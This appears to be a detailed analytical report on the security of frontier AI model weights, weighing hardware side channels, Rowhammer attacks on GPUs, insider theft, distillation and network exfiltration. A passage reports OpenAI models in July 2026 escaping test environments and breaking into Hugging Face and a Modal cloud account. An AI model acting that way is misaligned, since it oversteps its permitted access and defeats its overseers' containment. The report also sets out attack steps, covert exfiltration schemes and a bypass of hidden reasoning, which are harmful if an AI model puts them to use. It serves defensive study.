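Dividing a GPU between tenants does not necessarily hide its power readings. In a test described in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a program confined to a small partition of an Nvidia A100 could still read the whole GPU's power draw. Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should switch off these readings for sensitive uses.

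The sensors are far too slow to show individual multiplications. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the power reading on an A100 changes only about every 101 milliseconds, however often it is read. The GPU goes through about 140 million clock cycles between updates, compared with about 640 per sample in Kraken's antenna test.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. BarraCUDA needed about 300,000 traces for an 8-bit weight. If the noise varies independently from cycle to cycle, averaging over 140 million cycles means that the attacker needs about 140 million times as many readings:

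300,000 × 140 million ≈ 4 × 10¹³ readings

At ten readings a second, that would take more than 100,000 years. A busy service might use the same weight a thousand times between readings, which could cut the time to a little over a century. But the attacker would have to know all thousand inputs, and a large GPU would probably be noisier than the Jetson board.

#### Performance counters and timing

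Performance counters record events such as the number of bytes sent over a connection. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) read the counters for NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia GPUs, and could tell with about 98 percent accuracy which of 18 programs another user was running. On Google's cloud, they also detected activity in a separate virtual machine, after installing an older driver that still let them read the counters. These tests used the older P100 and V100 GPUs.

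Byte counts can reveal the size and timing of a program's work, but a matrix of a given size takes up the same number of bytes whatever weights it contains, so reading the counts more often would not reveal the weights.

Timing attacks have a similar limitation. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The GH200 automatically moves data into the GPU's memory when the GPU reads it often enough. Tenants in separate partitions still share the counters and the driver that control these moves, so one tenant's activity can delay another's.

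A spy program that timed its own data transfers could identify which language model its neighbour was running. It could also estimate the number of tokens processed, with an average error of 4.6. Nvidia did not consider this a security issue because the leak was coarse-grained. That is a fair assessment for weight theft, since the delays depend mainly on how much work the neighbour does and when. The finding is more serious for users' privacy.

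FPGAs in the cloud pose a greater risk, because a tenant can use the chip's rewirable circuits to build a fast power sensor. In a doctoral thesis, Meyers (2026) demonstrated power attacks on realistic neural-network accelerators built on FPGAs. But frontier models run mainly on GPUs, TPUs and similar chips, whose circuits tenants can't rewire.

#### Do frontier models share machines with strangers?

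All of these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model. Frontier developers do not publish enough about their servers to rule this out, but the size of their models makes it unlikely. Kimi K3's weights fill about two-thirds of the memory on each of the eight GPUs in AMD's test, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. The operator would gain little by renting out the rest. Customers of a chatbot share the model, but they normally only send it prompts and cannot run their own programs on its GPUs.

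### What the history of TEMPEST shows

TEMPEST is the government name for spying on equipment through its emissions, and for the standards for preventing it. According to a declassified history by the US National Security Agency (NSA), an engineer at Bell Labs discovered the problem during the Second World War. He noticed that an encryption machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory, and found that he could read the secret text from them.

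To convince the army, Bell's engineers set up their equipment about 25 metres from one of the army's code rooms, across a New York street. They recorded signals for an hour and recovered about three-quarters of the text within four hours.

States also used such leaks against one another. Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, described one case from the early 1960s in his memoir, *Spycatcher*. British intelligence could not break the French embassy's cipher, but found a faint second signal on the embassy's cable. It carried the unencrypted text, which had leaked through the cipher machine.

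The public learned much later how easy some of these attacks were. According to MIRI, the researcher Wim van Eck showed in 1985 that someone with an antenna outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen inside.

This is good evidence that states will go to great trouble to collect emissions, and that they may keep a successful method secret for decades. An intelligence agency may therefore be able to do more than published experiments on GPUs have shown.

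Past eavesdropping on teleprinters and screens is much weaker evidence that emissions can reveal a model's weights. A teleprinter handled one character at a time, and an hour of its traffic came to roughly 14 kilobytes, about one hundred-millionth the size of Kimi K3's weights. A screen redraws nearly the same picture dozens of times a second, so an eavesdropper can average out the noise. A single weight has only a slight effect on a GPU's signal. The old methods suit passwords, messages and encryption keys better because these are short. There is no public record of a state stealing a model's weights through emissions.

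### Blocking the signal

IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* divides the defences into shielding, filtering and distance, which keep a signal from reaching an eavesdropper. Masking and shuffling instead change the calculation so that the signal is less useful.

#### Distance

In the far field, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If the background noise stays the same, the number of traces the attacker needs rises by the same factor. The two million traces at one metre would become 200 million at 10 metres and 20 billion at 100 metres. If each trace took 10 milliseconds, recording them would take 23 days at 10 metres and more than six years at 100 metres.

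A better antenna would recover some of the lost signal, while walls and other machines would weaken it further. The cost of keeping attackers at a distance is mostly land and fencing, which many large data centers already have, but distance does not protect against someone inside the building.

#### Shielding and filtered power

Horvath and colleagues say metal shielding would solve the far-field problem. MIRI cites tests in which enclosures designed to an NSA specification weakened radio signals by 100 decibels between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. That cuts the signal's power by a factor of ten billion, so an attacker outside would need about ten billion times as many traces. The SL5 draft calls for racks that meet this specification.

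MIRI estimates that the steel to enclose eight racks would cost only $310 to $445 as raw material. The openings for air, power cables, cooling water and optical fibre are the difficult parts, because a signal can escape through any of them.

Signals can also leave through the power cables, so a shielded enclosure needs filters on them. These block high frequencies, including GPU clock frequencies. Commercial filters typically let through signals of up to several kilohertz, so an outsider might still see when the machines were busy. MIRI expects filters to be the largest equipment cost, but found their price hard to estimate because manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order.

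None of this stops a near-field attacker, who is already inside the shield.

#### Masking and shuffling

Masking randomly splits each secret value into parts, with a new split every time the chip runs the calculation. Suppose the weight is 3 and the input is 2. The chip might split the weight into 10 and −7, multiply each part by 2, and add the results: 20 − 14 = 6. In the next run it might use −4 and 7. The answer is the same, but neither part reveals the weight on its own.

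Splitting each value into two parts is expensive for a large model because it requires two multiplications where one was enough. Since multiplications take up most of the running time, the operator might need close to twice as many accelerators to provide the same service. Non-linear steps add further computation. Higher-order attacks, the kind that Kraken adapted, may still defeat this defense.

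*BlackJack* uses a different defence, shuffling the order of the multiplications. This adds less arithmetic than masking, but it could slow a GPU, which gets much of its speed from processing data in a fixed, carefully planned order. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues warn that masking also slows computation, but they do not estimate by how much.

They also suggest a defense with less overhead. Many layers add a constant, called a bias, at the end of each sum. If the chip started each sum from the bias instead of zero, an attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 16-bit numbers, that raises the search from 16 bits to 32. This would not help in layers without a bias.

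### A plan for retrofitting a data center

MIRI's study, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed public estimate of what it would cost to block these signals in an AI data center. The study considers an international agreement rather than theft. In its scenario, countries agree to limit how they use AI chips and to let each other's inspectors monitor their data centers. The inspectors tap the network cables to see what the chips are doing, and a data center's owner might try to smuggle data past the taps, using hidden transmitters if necessary.

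The study assumes an owner who will exploit any gap but can't risk being caught. The defence can therefore rely on deterrence as well as on physical barriers. It also doesn't have to stop every leak, only to keep the total down to a few kilobits a second. The limit comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

*C* is the maximum number of bits a second, *B* is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies available), and *S/N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The defender can reduce *C* by weakening the signal or adding noise. For example, to limit a 1 GHz channel to one kilobit a second, the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

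The proposed measures cover each path out of a group of eight racks:

| Path | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Radio | Metal enclosure, metal sheets between racks, a jammer, and an antenna listening for hidden transmitters |
| Power cables | Filters, plus added noise at the low frequencies that filters let through |
| Cooling pipes and water | Electrical grounding, and a tank where the water falls through air to break the path for sound |
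| Optical fibre | Equipment that receives each signal and sends out a fresh copy, or sensors that look for hidden signals |
| Sound and vibration | Gaps between racks and vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Hidden hardware | Unannounced inspections, X-rays, and taking some machines apart |

The inspectors can still receive signals on their own antenna while the jammer is running. They know exactly what noise the jammer produces, so they can subtract it from what they receive, which the owner cannot do.

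MIRI estimates that the equipment for each eight-rack enclosure would cost $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million a rack, that is 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the cost of the machines. Each rack in the example holds 72 GPUs, so a data center with 100,000 GPUs would need about 174 enclosures, costing $6 million to $26 million in total. Guards and inspections would cost extra. Taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time.

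These figures are preliminary. They come from a three-week survey of existing research and assume mass production of parts that manufacturers now make in small numbers. MIRI recommends building a prototype and having experts attack it before anyone relies on the design.

Protecting weights from an outside thief should be easier in most respects, because the owner would be on the defender's side and the thief would have to rely on accidental emissions, which are much weaker than a transmitter's signal. If a supplier had planted a transmitter, the same enclosure would help contain its signal.

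But a limit strict enough to protect weights may not protect encryption keys. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 79 years, while a 256-bit key would take a twentieth of a second. A developer that relies on encryption would therefore need a much stricter limit around any machine that handles its keys.

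## Which routes to the weights are easier?

Anyone who can get into a data center, or into the software that runs it, usually has an easier way to the weights than measuring the hardware's emissions. They could copy the file, bribe someone who can read it, or break into a supplier. They could also train a substitute on the model's answers instead of stealing the weights.

No one has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights by any route. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since.

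### What has leaked so far

Smaller or less closely guarded models have leaked. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, and the weights of its image model soon spread online. The model was a customised version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download.

In 2023, about a week after Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who had applied for them, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The leak included the largest version, with 65 billion parameters. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The file was a lower-precision version of an older model, so it worked but was not an exact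 copy.

Meta and Mistral had both already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into either company to get them. Once weights are shared, their security depends on the least careful person who has a copy.

In January 2026, in the best-known prosecution of an AI engineer, a US jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and the software that manages them, but the case did not involve model weights. Over about a year, he pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned it into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. That method works for documents, but nobody could move a terabyte of weights that way.

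AI companies have accidentally exposed other secrets. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic mistakenly published nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours. OpenAI briefly let some customers select unreleased models in its coding tool, Codex. They could use the models but not copy their weights.

### Insiders

An employee who can already read the weights can steal them without a probe or a software flaw. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example. Suppose a company lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each of them would not steal them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody steals the weights is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent is illustrative, not a measured rate, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9 percent, the chance of no theft rises to about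 95 percent.

Requiring two people to approve access makes theft harder. Anthropic introduced this rule in 2025 as one of more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, according to *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Using Nevo's figures, there is a 64 percent chance that the 50 employees include at least one willing thief, but only a 26 percent chance that they include two, who would also have to find each other.

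A government can try to recruit an employee or pressure one into helping. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes Anthropic's policy as placing "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" outside the scope of the same security standard. An earlier version of the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Experts consulted by RAND for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. The study concerned research ideas, which an employee can pass on in conversation. Recruiting someone to steal weights may be just as easy, but that person would still have to copy an enormous file without being stopped.

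### Stolen logins, software flaws and suppliers

An outsider can gain an insider's access by stealing a login or exploiting a software flaw. Nevo called machine-learning software "shockingly insecure", even compared with other software. Companies build it in a hurry, it relies on a lot of outside code, and some widely used tools carry a warning that they are not meant for secure environments.

A state may also have a stock of flaws that nobody else knows about. Chinese rules require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to tell the government about the flaws they find. According to Nevo, the government passes this information on to its hacking units.

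AI has made such flaws easier to find since that interview in 2024. Meserole (2026) told the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 previously unknown flaws in widely used software by the summer of 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in CyBench, a test of hacking skills. Meserole, who heads an industry group funded by the leading developers, also said that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea were using AI agents at every stage of their attacks.

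In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs that the models were exploiting flaws and escaping from their test environments. *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the models also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. These break-ins are direct evidence that AI models can now break into companies that AI developers rely on, though neither is known to have exposed a closed frontier model's weights.

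Attacking one supplier can give hackers access to many companies at once. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers hid a backdoor in a routine software update. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the hackers picked more than 200 of them to spy on, including Microsoft and several US government departments. Investigators attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

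The hackers were inside those networks for about 14 months before anyone detected them. A theft of weights could go unnoticed for just as long, which is one reason the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none have happened.

### Getting a terabyte out of the building

A remote thief who reaches the weights still has to send them out over the network. Developers can slow this by limiting outgoing data. The limits can be low because customers mostly receive text, which takes up very little space, while the weights fill a terabyte or more. In 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and aimed eventually to set them so low that it would probably catch a thief before the transfer finished.

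A thief who can send 10 gigabytes a day, a little under 1 megabit a second, would need 100 days to send one terabyte. If the developer has a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent.

The thief can improve those odds by compressing the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small language model about 16-fold. The table shows how the same compression would change the theft of a one-terabyte model, again assuming a 1 percent daily chance of detection.

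| Data the thief can send per day | Time for 1 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time after 16-fold compression | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 99 percent | 1.5 hours | Over 99 percent |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 37 percent | 6 days | 94 percent |
| 5 GB | 200 days | 13 percent | 12.5 days | 88 percent |

Compression on this scale damages the model, so the thief has to retrain it afterwards. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about 1.15 bits per weight, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of its original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only 1.6 percent.

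A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight and with far less retraining, it scored 48.5 percent on the same test, compared with about 70 percent for the original. Compression also saves less if each weight already takes up few bits. At 1.15 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up about 400 gigabytes, a quarter of its present size. Sending that at 5 gigabytes a day would take 80 days instead of 312.

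#### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

A developer that inspects its outgoing traffic would notice a stream of raw weights. Brown and colleagues therefore imagine a thief who controls the server, opens fake customer accounts, and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them. The number of days needed is:

T = M · c / (E · N · s)

*M* is the size of the model, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the data each account receives per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

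Ten pages of text come to about 30 kilobytes. If 10,000 accounts each receive that much per day and a tenth of it can carry hidden data, the thief gets 30 megabytes a day. Stealing one terabyte would take about 90 years, or nearly six years after 16-fold compression. If each account instead received half an hour of speech a day, which is about 14 megabytes, the theft would take about 70 days, or less than five after compression. A service that produces audio or video is therefore much harder to protect in this way than one that produces only text.

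Developers can also check the model's answers for hidden data. A language model picks its words partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted second server with the same seed can repeat the calculation and flag words the model was unlikely to have picked. Some hidden data could still get through because rounding differs slightly between machines.

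Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested this on a model with 30 billion parameters in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). They cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5 percent. At that level, stealing a one-terabyte model undetected from a service that sends out one terabyte a day would take at least 200 days, up from about one.

Limiting how much data each server can send out is not enough if the thief controls many servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each send out one ten-thousandth of the model. For a one-terabyte model, that is only 100 megabytes per server, so the developer also has to limit the total sent by all servers.

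*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a stricter design. The most capable model would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the customer. Very little data would then have to leave the servers that hold the most capable model's weights.

#### What a side channel avoids

These limits apply only to data that leaves over the network. An antenna outside the secure area receives its signal through the air, and a technician can carry a recording out by hand. Neither method leaves an entry in the network logs. This is the main advantage of a side channel over a remote break-in.

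An insider can also get around the network limits by copying the whole model onto one portable drive. This normally leaves a record on the server, while recording the server's emissions does not. But the recordings can be far larger than the weights. The earlier estimate was 60 terabytes for each probe position.

A thief who steals only the encryption key this way gets just part of the advantage, because they still have to take the encrypted file out past the network limits or on a drive.

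### Copying the model through its answers

#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The result is at best a functional copy, because the new model has its own weights. Developers routinely distill their own models, but most forbid competitors from doing so.

According to Just Security, a website on national security law, Microsoft's researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use its models.

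In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from the models, often through resellers that hid who the customers were. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

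China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry defended distillation as common practice, said some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

The American advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release them until August and September 2025. The agencies also describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which is much harder to establish than that the companies collected the data. Still, the two governments disagree mainly about whether the practice is legitimate, and neither suggests that anyone obtained weights.

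Distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals, according to Brown and colleagues. Meserole warns that distilled models may also lack the originals' safeguards, because distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its refusals.

The answers are more useful for training if they include the model's reasoning, so developers hide it. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) quotes research that found a way around this. Developers send customers the reasoning in encrypted form so that customers can return it with their next request. The researchers gave the encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same developer and got that model to write out the text. This worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers also recovered 182 login credentials from encrypted reasoning that developers had posted publicly without knowing what it contained.

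#### Calculating a layer from the outputs

A second method recovers real weights, but only a few of them. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers, which may be a few thousand long, into a score for every token in a vocabulary that may have 100,000 tokens. Because there are far fewer internal numbers than scores, the scores follow a pattern that the layer's weights determine.

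Suppose a model has one internal number and three tokens, and the last layer's weights are 1, 2 and −1. If the internal number is 3, the scores are 3, 6 and −3, and if it is 5, they are 5, 10 and −5. An attacker who sees only the scores can tell that their ratio is always 1 : 2 : −1, which gives the weights up to an unknown scale. The same principle applies to a model with thousands of internal numbers, but the attacker needs thousands of outputs and some linear algebra.

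Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The method can't recover earlier layers because their non-linear steps break the simple pattern. It is much cheaper than a physical attack on the same layer, but the thief still lacks nearly all of the model.

### The routes compared

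The table compares these routes with the two kinds of hardware side channel. The detection entries are rough judgments, since nobody has measured the risk of being detected for most of the routes.

| Route | Access needed | What the thief gets | Time | Chance of detection | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Permission to read the weights | Exact copy | Hours with a portable drive | High if the developer logs access and requires two people | No confirmed case for a closed frontier model |
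| Stolen login or software flaw | Remote | Exact copy, or a functional copy if compressed | Hours without network limits, weeks or months with them | Rises with each day of the transfer | NovelAI in 2022; no confirmed frontier case |
| Compromised supplier | A supplier's updates or equipment | Same as for a software flaw | Months of preparation, then the transfer | Low at first; 14 months passed in the SolarWinds case | Yes for other data, not known for weights |
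| Stray copy | A customer, partner or researcher who has the weights | Exact or lower-precision copy | Hours | Low until someone publishes the copy | LLaMA in 2023, Mistral in 2024 |
| Distillation | Customer accounts | Weaker functional copy | Weeks or months | Moderate, since heavy use stands out | Yes, according to US agencies |
| Calculation from outputs | A customer account that shows scores | The last layer | Hours or days | Low or moderate | Yes, by researchers |
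| Interposer that steals a key | An open server, control of its software, and the encrypted file | Exact copy | Minutes for the key, then the transfer | Moderate during installation and transfer | Keys only, by researchers |
| Power or electromagnetic measurement | A probe on the chip or an antenna nearby | A few weights or layers so far | Days of recording, then possibly impossible analysis | No network log, but someone may find the equipment | On small devices, by researchers |

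Power and electromagnetic attacks are weakest on the most important criterion, since no one has used them to obtain a working copy of a large model. Being hard to detect is of little use if the thief gets only a few thousand weights. A stolen login, a bribed employee or a stray copy could provide the complete model, and all three have led to thefts or leaks of other valuable data.

Secrecy could still matter a great deal to a state, because a developer that discovers a theft can warn its government, look for the thief and tighten its security. But Rinberg and colleagues point out that a slow theft may produce an outdated model. Nevo is less reassured, because a model that can help someone cause serious harm remains dangerous after its developer releases a better one.

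### Will thieves turn to side channels when the easy routes close?

Thieves tend to choose the easiest route that works. If developers restrict access, limit outgoing data and encrypt the weights, the remaining routes become relatively more attractive. This is the best argument for taking hardware side channels seriously before anyone has used one for a major theft. Shielded rooms and trusted suppliers take years to arrange, so a developer that waits for the first case may not have them in time.

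The argument works better for some hardware attacks than for others. Encrypting the weights makes the key more valuable, and researchers have already extracted keys from current servers with cheap interposers. But closing the other routes does not make a power measurement of a large model more complete. A thief with enough computing power for the larger search estimated earlier would still do better to train a new model, perhaps using distillation.

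The easier routes are also still largely open. AI has made software flaws easier to find and exploit, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that this already affects AI companies. Meserole expects the greatest effect on organisations with weak defences, which skilled hackers once ignored as not worth the effort. Some of a frontier developer's suppliers and customers probably fit that description, even if the developer itself is well protected.

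Developers can use the same AI tools to find and repair flaws first. If they succeed, software attacks could become harder again, and hardware attacks would become relatively more valuable. Even then, a thief would probably try to bribe a technician or plant a memory device before attempting to read trillions of weights from a chip's emissions.

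## Which hardware attacks threaten a model's integrity more than its secrecy?

An attacker may be able to sabotage a model by changing a single bit, whereas stealing it requires nearly all of its weights. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file contains about 12.5 trillion bits, and a copy that lacks most of them is worthless. One changed bit can do so much damage because each answer depends on long chains of sums, and one wildly wrong value can corrupt everything calculated after it.

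Fault attacks threaten a model's integrity more than its secrecy. An attacker can use them to break a model without measuring its weights, whereas passive extraction has to recover the weights one by one.

### What one flipped bit can do

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit (*s*), five exponent bits (*e*) and ten fraction bits (*m*):

value = (−1)ˢ · 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ · (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, the sign and fraction are zero and the exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, which changes the weight to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flips in other positions do much less damage.

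| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

Most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is always 0, so flipping that bit to 1 makes almost any of them enormous. This doesn't always ruin the model. If multiplying the weight by its input gives a huge negative number, for example, ReLU may turn the result into zero. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier simulations in which almost half the weights were vulnerable and a single flip could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 99 percent.

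Lower precision limits the damage a flipped bit can do. Each of Kimi K3's 4-bit weights has only 16 possible values, so flipping a bit can't make one 65,536 times larger. The scaling factors are a better target because each one multiplies a whole block of weights.

### How Rowhammer works on a GPU

Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row every few tens of milliseconds. Each time a program accesses a row, the neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. A program that accesses one row thousands of times between refreshes can drain a cell in a neighbouring row until its bit flips. That bit may belong to a different program, in memory the attacker has no permission to access.

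Researchers have known about Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, from the University of Toronto, were the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card whose GDDR6 graphics memory sits on separate chips around the processor.

GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as CPU memory, so a single thread could not hammer it fast enough to flip bits. Running many threads in parallel raised the rate to almost 500,000 accesses per refresh period, about five times the single-thread rate. The weakest bit flipped after about 12,300 accesses to one nearby row.

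The memory also has a built-in defence, which tracks frequently accessed rows and refreshes their neighbours early. On the A6000 it could track only 16 rows at once. Lin and colleagues overwhelmed it by hammering 24 rows in turn, most of them decoys. That still left about 16,000 accesses for the row next to their target.

### From wrong answers to control of the machine

#### GPUHammer

With error-correcting code (ECC) switched off, the attack flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory tested. Lin and colleagues tried four of these flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two hit the top exponent bit, and in the worst case accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 0.02 percent. The other two hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

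The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU. The attacker first searched their own GPU memory for a bit that would flip, then released that piece of memory just before the victim's program requested some. The victim used a popular memory manager that immediately reuses released memory, so the model's weights were stored in the memory containing that bit. The attacker didn't choose which weight to damage, but moved the model and tried again, and eight attempts were enough on average to destroy almost all of its accuracy.

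Nvidia confirmed the problem and recommended ECC. In its July 2025 notice, Nvidia pointed out that ECC had stopped the attack, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). But ECC slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6 percent of the memory, so some operators leave it off.

#### Attacks on the page tables

In spring 2026, three new attacks targeted page tables instead of weights. A page table maps the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory, which determines what memory the program can reach. If attackers can rewrite their own page table, they can read and change anything on the GPU.

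*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes the first two, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both also gave the attacker control of the host computer's memory, but only when the IOMMU was disabled. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach, and it is off by default on many machines.

The third attack, by Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, worked with the IOMMU on. It again used an A6000 without ECC:

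1. The attacker hammers memory to find a bit that flips in a useful position. This took about three hours per usable bit.
2. They fill the GPU's memory until the driver places one of their page tables on that bit.
3. They flip the bit, which changes an address in the table. One of the flips moved the address by 16 megabytes.
4. They arrange for another of their page tables to be at the new address. They can now edit that table like ordinary data and point it at any memory on the GPU.

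Once the attacker had found the bit, the remaining steps took 17 seconds on average. Lin and colleagues then used flaws in Nvidia's driver to gain root access, or full control of the host's operating system. Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice.

Researchers have also sabotaged image classifiers by changing a single instruction in cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that multiplies matrices. The accuracy of five classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, while their speed changed by less than 7 percent. The weights were intact, so an operator who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

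#### GPUThor

In August 2026, the Toronto group's *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC was not enough protection. Earlier attacks had spent most of their accesses on decoys. GPUThor accessed the important rows about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

Two discoveries made the attack possible. The GPU merges repeated requests for the same row if they come from one warp, but it doesn't merge requests from different warps for different parts of the row. The built-in defence appeared to act only once every 72 refresh intervals, which allowed longer and more intense access patterns.

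With ECC off, Lin and colleagues produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Flips in useful positions were now so common that the complete attack, including the search for one, gained root access in about a minute:

| Card (all with GDDR6 memory) | Flips per gigabyte | Time to root with GPUThor | Time with GPUHammer's method |
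|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 0.6 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 1.1 minutes | 21.9 hours |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 1.2 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 1.2 minutes | 6.9 hours |

With ECC on, the attack took about four days of preparation and then less than two minutes to gain control of the GPU's memory. The ECC on these cards protects 16 bytes at a time. It corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but three can look like a single error in a fourth bit. The GPU then flips that bit, which was correct, and continues with corrupted data.

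Two flips can also be enough. The GPU detects them but keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver shuts it down, and the attacker needs less than one millisecond to gain root access. This version works only with the IOMMU off. The three-flip version works with it on or off, but Lin and colleagues found only one suitable case.

An attacker who only wants to cause disruption needs much less preparation. Hammering an A6000's memory with ECC enabled caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card. At typical repair times, errors at that rate would take the machine offline for about five and a half hours a day.

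The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack worked on all four cards with ECC on. The GPUThor paper demonstrates this only for the A6000, because the cloud service that supplied the other three cards did not let the researchers turn ECC on.

Nvidia published a new security notice on 21 August. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, the company still recommends ECC, but together with using the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. Monitoring is imperfect because the GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

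| Attack | GPU and memory | ECC | What the attacker gained | Nvidia's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | Off | Accuracy cut from 80 percent to 0.02 percent | Recommended ECC |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | Off | Control of the host's memory, with the IOMMU off | Standing advice to use ECC |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | Off | All GPU memory, and root access with the IOMMU on | Said it might update its notice |
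| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, GDDR6 | Off on all four; also on for the A6000 | Root access | New notice in August 2026 |

### Does it work on data-center memory?

Frontier models run mainly on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and no published attack has flipped bits in the HBM of a working accelerator. GPUHammer found no flips on Nvidia's A100, and GPUThor found none on the A30. GPUThor also failed on several newer cards with graphics memory, including the L4 and L40, which Nvidia sells for data centers.
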